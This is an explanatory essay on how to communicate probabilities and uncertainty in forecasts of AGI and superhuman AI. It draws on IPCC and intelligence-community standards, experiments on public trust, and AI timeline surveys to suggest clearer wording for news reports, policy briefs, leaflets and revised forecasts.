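The claim that scientists expect AGI before 2040 would be far more useful if it included a probability and a definition of AGI. Writers often leave these details out for fear that uncertainty will confuse people or make them distrust the forecast. Researchers have tested both worries, mostly with statements about climate change and official statistics. Readers misunderstand words such as "likely", but adding numbers helps, and a numerical range usually reduces trust only slightly.

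### How people read probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a chance above 90%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these words as the IPCC intends.

Researchers paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community $10 each to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the wording. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each probability term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

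| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When no numbers were given, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If someone calls superhuman AI by 2040 "very unlikely" and means a chance below 10%, readers could think the chance is one in three.

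The table of definitions helped very little. Of the people who could open it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who had no table. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, but 41% of best estimates were still outside the official ranges, down from 53%. Readers' age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not consistently explain their answers.

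Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, and people again read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of participants understood the IPCC's meaning from words alone and 40% did when they also saw numbers, so most people misunderstood it even with the numbers.

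Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public put "very likely" at a mean of 62%, far below the Illinois volunteers' median of 86%. The two groups differ, and a few very low answers pull down a mean much more than a median. Even so, someone who reads that a company "expects" powerful AI can't assume that other readers will take the word to mean the same probability.

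Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside every probability word and to narrow the range where the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)". In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ones, about 11 percentage points wide for "very likely" instead of 23.

Budescu and colleagues also recommend defining the event as precisely as possible. Their volunteers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways too, so the vagueness of the event may not be the cause. If it is, AGI is a particularly bad event to describe with a probability word, because readers have to guess both what the event is and how probable it is.

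### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with about 5,800 participants. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

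The average trust rating was 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence about uncertainty. Only the sentence made a statistically significant difference. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and an explicit verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly affected trust in the people who produced the number.

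The form of the range also affects trust. In the third experiment, readers trusted a fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as the figure alone. They trusted the number less when they saw only the range, or "±99,000". This suggests reporting the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel as "2050, with a middle range from 2039 to 2065" rather than giving the range alone. Adding the word "estimated" made no difference, because readers didn't notice that it implied uncertainty.

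On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers of a real article saw the unemployment rate stated in one of three ways. Those who read that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

These results may not carry over to forecasts of superhuman AI. All five experiments were about present or past facts, which statisticians can measure, and most of the ranges were modest. By contrast, Eli Lifland's August 2026 range for the Automated Coder ran from 2027 to 2070. Readers may also not recognize how wide that range is. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the unemployment range did not make the figure seem more uncertain, probably because participants had no other range to compare it with.

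Stating uncertainty may also reduce trust more for a forecast than for a statistic. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study of predicted COVID-19 deaths in which people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. The researchers thought a range "may be more intellectually honest" but said that it eroded public confidence. AI forecasts are more like these predictions than like unemployment figures, though predictions of deaths during a pandemic are unusually charged.

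Telling the public that experts disagree seems to do more damage than giving a range. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 papers containing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. By their count, showing that experts or evidence disagreed had negative effects in 17 of the papers and a positive main effect in none. They conclude that error ranges and probabilities had only positive effects or none, although their own table includes a paper in which ranges raised trust but made the source seem less expert.

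A more recent analysis of 43 papers gives less support for stating uncertainty in numbers. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) finds that disagreement has a small negative effect, of 0.12 standard deviations. It contrasts both disagreement and technical uncertainty, which includes ranges and probabilities, with admitting gaps in knowledge, which has a small positive effect.

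A negative effect in these reviews is not always a bad outcome. In many of the 17 papers, people who read about disagreement concluded that scientists were less certain, and for AI timelines they would be right. A writer who hid the disagreement to protect the forecast's credibility would mislead readers about how certain scientists are.

Telling people that experts agree can also backfire. Gustafson and Rice describe research in which people read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher percentages raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, possibly because they confirmed a suspicion of collusion.

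### An experiment with AI dates

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of forecast dates by randomly dividing 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read that experts predicted job losses from "transformative AI" by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. Everyone then answered questions about losing jobs to AI and about policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

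Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned or more supportive of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, reading a forecast increased concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than the earlier dates, but they did not test this.

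The survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away and AI agents could do very little. The same dates might be more believable now. Participants read one short text, which was about jobs rather than extinction or loss of control. A campaign that repeats its message for a year could have a larger effect.

Menon and Zhang varied only the year. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the probability or range in an AI forecast, so the results for climate change and unemployment are the best available guide to how people would read such a forecast.

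### Two official standards

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies distinguish the probability of an event from the quality of the evidence for that probability. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A forecaster might also give superhuman AI a 50% chance by 2040, but only with low confidence, because one new result could change the figure to 30% or 70%.

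*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how the climate panel states uncertainty. The IPCC expresses confidence in words, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. According to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, authors judge confidence from the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and from how far the evidence and experts agree. The IPCC expresses likelihood separately, on a numerical scale. IPCC text on GreenFacts allows authors to base likelihood on expert opinion as well as on statistics and models, so they could in principle base the likelihood of superhuman AI by 2040 on a survey of AI researchers.

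The American standard for expressing uncertainty in intelligence analysis grew out of an intelligence failure. In October 2002 an official estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used terms such as "confidence" without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how analysts express uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned this into a rule in 2007. The current version, *ICD 203* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to explain how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement.

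| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Above 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

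The IPCC's terms overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". ICD 203 divides the scale into separate bands that meet at their edges.

### Applying the standards to 2040

Translating some of the main forecasts into both vocabularies produces an awkward result:

| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2040 | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | About 12% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
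| AGI, experts on the LEAP panel, spring 2026 | About 22% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| HLMI, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | About 38% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| Full automation, Ege Erdil, November 2026 | About 50% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance |
| General AI, Metaculus, November 2026 | About 80% | Likely | On the border of likely and very likely |

A climate scientist would call the researchers' forecast for HLMI "about as likely as not", while an intelligence analyst using ICD 203 would call it "unlikely". A journalist who quoted either term without the number could start a dispute between people who agree on the forecast. ICD 203 also puts 22% and 38% in the same band, although the second is almost twice the first.

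The larger difficulty is choosing which row to report. An IPCC author team reads the evidence and agrees on one likelihood. No comparable body does this for superhuman AI, and published forecasts range from "very unlikely" to "likely" even before any adjustment for their different milestones. An average of the five rows, about 40%, would combine a forecast about every physical job with one about passing four tests.

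Confidence is easier to assign, and by the IPCC's criteria it should be low for any single probability of superhuman AI by 2040. METR's time horizons are fairly good evidence about software tasks but much weaker evidence about all cognitive work. The surveys disagree, and nobody has a record of successfully forecasting anything comparable.

Readers can easily mistake "low confidence" for "low probability". If a report gave superhuman AI "a 40% chance by 2040 (low confidence)", some readers would probably take this to mean that it won't happen. It would be clearer to write that the chance is about 40% and that new evidence could easily move it a long way in either direction.

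Neither vocabulary has a term for the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain the assumptions behind a judgement, so an intelligence analyst could include this condition among them. But the people reading the forecast partly control whether this assumption holds. A minister who reads that superhuman AI is "likely" needs to know whether the forecast already allows for what ministers might do.

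### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments is a report that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl led the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

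Bengio and colleagues describe several courses that AI progress could take by 2030 instead of giving a date for AGI. The law firm Wiggin quotes them as finding it "plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Computer Weekly reports that their reasons include companies' enormous investments, which suggest that developers expect further gains, and possible shortages of energy, good data or chips, which could hold progress back. They treat the effect on society as a separate question because it depends on how people use AI.

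This presentation doesn't combine conflicting views into a false average, and it names causes that readers can watch for, such as a shortage of chips. It has also held up reasonably well. The February text allowed for both accelerating and steady progress, and nine months later METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, while Google DeepMind had just reported a steady rate.

However, a forecast that allows for nearly everything is hard to use. "Plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a government would prepare very differently for each. The IPCC's critics worry that readers misinterpret words it has defined, but Bengio and colleagues leave "plausible" undefined. Experts can put numbers on such scenarios, as the economists did when they gave moderate or rapid progress by 2030 an average chance of 61.4%. Bengio and colleagues could report the range of probabilities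 their contributors give to each scenario without asking them to agree on a single figure. Trowers & Hamlins, another law firm, notes that the report already includes specific forecasts alongside its scenarios.

### Whether a warning should name a year

People who believe that superhuman AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether to tell the public when it might arrive. Some name an early year, as in the title *AI 2027*. Others fear that warnings will lose credibility if that year passes without it.

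Honesty is probably the best argument for naming a date. A forecaster who thinks AI companies will more likely than not automate their research by 2028 hides something important by saying only that it may happen one day. The date also determines which policies make sense. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate is a reasonable response to a danger expected in 2045, but it would come too late for one expected in 2029. And a dated warning can turn out wrong, which gives the forecaster a reason to be careful and everyone else a way to check the forecast.

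Whether early dates create urgency is more doubtful. Menon and Zhang's participants did not become more worried when the date moved from 2060 to 2026, and they may have found the earlier dates unbelievable. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them even when each step follows from the one before. These findings concern the general public. Officials and researchers who already follow AI, an important part of the audience for *AI 2027*, may respond to a date quite differently.

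The case against giving the public a date is that missing it could damage forecasters' credibility. In September, six weeks before he and his colleagues moved to earlier dates, Daniel Kokotajlo told US senators that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If listeners remember only the year, he has about an even chance of looking wrong, even if his forecast is well calibrated. Radiologists still bring up Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about their profession, and a failed date for superhuman AI would be far more memorable. It would also hurt the credibility of people who had given later dates, because the public would be unlikely to remember who said what. Newspapers had already reported in January 2026 that forecasts had moved later, partly because they compared a most likely year with a median.

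In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn about superintelligence without naming a year. The title is a conditional claim about what follows from building superintelligence, and its truth doesn't depend on whether that happens in 2028 or 2058. If they are right, governments need to act before anyone builds it, and arguing about the date wastes time. A warning without a date can also attract people who disagree about timing, as the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* did.

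If a forecast gives no date, the absence of superintelligence can never count against it. Such a forecast also doesn't help an official decide whether to spend money this year or wait ten years for better evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that if the consequence is extinction, waiting is unacceptable almost regardless of the date, but this would persuade only someone who already accepts their view of the danger.

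Trippenbach and colleagues think both approaches rely too much on extinction. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. They argue that phrases like "everyone dies" attract attention but make people defensive, and that people relate more easily to harms they can imagine happening to their own families.

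The test by Trippenbach and colleagues is useful evidence about which subjects move people, but it does not compare dated warnings with undated ones. They also want to mobilise the public in support of regulation, so they judge a message by its effect rather than by how accurately it conveys the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is the main danger might reasonably refuse to talk about jobs instead.

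Campaigners may not need a frightening date to win support for particular policies. In a first round of message tests, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei worked fairly well in convincing liberals that such worries were justified, but failed to convince conservatives. Quoting a date from the head of an AI company may therefore add less authority than campaigners expect.

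A forecaster who gives probabilities for several years can keep much of the urgency of an early date without relying on that date alone. In August, before the group's November revision, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Those figures could have supported a warning that governments should prepare at once because there was a one-in-ten chance that they had less than a year. If the Automated Coder had not arrived by 2028, the warning would still have been reasonable. Such a warning is harder to shorten to a slogan, and some newspapers would no doubt quote only 2027.

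### One claim, rewritten three times

"Scientists expect AGI before 2040" resembles the summary line in Live Science, which the surveys behind it don't support. Each of the following replacements gives the milestone, the source and its date, a probability, the spread of views and the main condition:

| Where it appears | Sentence |
|---|---|
| News report | In an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers collectively gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047 if science continues undisrupted, though individual dates for even odds ranged from less than seven years away to more than fifty. |
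| Policy brief | In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI (a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation) an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039; AI safety leaders surveyed in February gave even odds of automating more than 90% of jobs by 2033. |
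| Campaign leaflet | Unless someone slows it down, AI could match top human experts at virtually all mental work before 2028: forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the chance at 35–65% when they revised their dates in November 2026, although a broader panel of experts asked that spring gave a similar milestone only about a one-in-five chance by 2039. |

The news sentence uses 2047 because the researchers published that date. An editor who wants a figure for 2040 could write "about 38%", but should add that it was calculated from the survey's results. If there is room for a second sentence, the article should also mention that a question about every occupation, instead of every task, gave a date of 2116.

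A writer with room for only one of those dates should choose the one that fits the subject. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) surveyed the Swedish public about when machines could do all types of jobs as well as people. It compared their answers with the experts' date for occupations, 2116, and noted that the date for tasks was much earlier.

The policy brief keeps the panel's two probabilities separate because officials may want to use them that way. Multiplying them gives the 20% that appears in the leaflet as "one in five". The brief should also explain that the 2033 forecast differs because it covers physical jobs and comes from people who work on AI risks. The definition of AGI should not be in a footnote, because the IPCC's separate table did little to help Budescu's readers.

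The leaflet was the hardest to write fairly. Its 35–65% comes from the AI Futures Project's November update, which replaced the more cautious figures that Lifland gave in August and Kokotajlo gave the Senate in September, so the sentence has to give the month. A campaign for slowing AI will naturally choose one of the earliest forecasts, which is honest as long as the leaflet names the group that made it. The second half of the sentence is meant to keep readers from assuming that most experts agree. A campaigner might want to cut it, since evidence of disagreement tends to weaken a message, but an opponent could then point to the broader panel and accuse the campaign of hiding the disagreement.

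None of the three sentences uses "likely" or "expected". None refers to "scientists" without specifying which ones, because computer scientists, economists and safety researchers have given quite different answers.

### Announcing a revised forecast

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, but a change can look like an admission of failure. There seems to be no experiment on how best to announce a change, so the advice here is based on announcements that went wrong and on the intelligence standard.

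A revised forecast needs to use the same milestone and the same statistic as the old one. The AI Futures Project could have avoided much of the confusion over Kokotajlo's dates in January by putting his old and new medians next to each other. It also helps to say how much of the change comes from new evidence and how much from time passing.

The invented forecaster from the beginning, who in December 2026 gave even odds by the end of 2033, can show how this works. Suppose two years pass without superhuman AI. With no other news, the median would move to the end of 2034. But suppose that new evidence about automated research persuades the forecaster that the median wait from December 2028 is only four years, with the same spread as before. The announcement might read:

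> The median forecast for AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks has moved from the end of 2033 to the end of 2032. Two years have passed without such AI, which alone would have moved the median to the end of 2034, but new evidence about automated research moved it two years earlier. The chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2040 has risen from 76% to about 87%. There is a 10% chance that it arrives by early 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives after spring 2043. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If automated research stops speeding up progress during 2029, the median will move later.

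Someone who compared only the two medians would think the evidence had moved the forecast by one year, when the actual shift was two. The announcement's last sentence follows ODNI's directive, which recommends that analysts identify, where appropriate, what would change their level of uncertainty. It commits the forecaster to a reason for the next revision before anyone knows whether the forecast will move earlier or later.

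Forecasters should say plainly when a revision corrects a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its 23% figure but kept the number, because the experts' views had not changed. A forecaster who changes the milestone or a condition, as the AI Futures Project did in August, should publish the new forecast under both the old and new terms.
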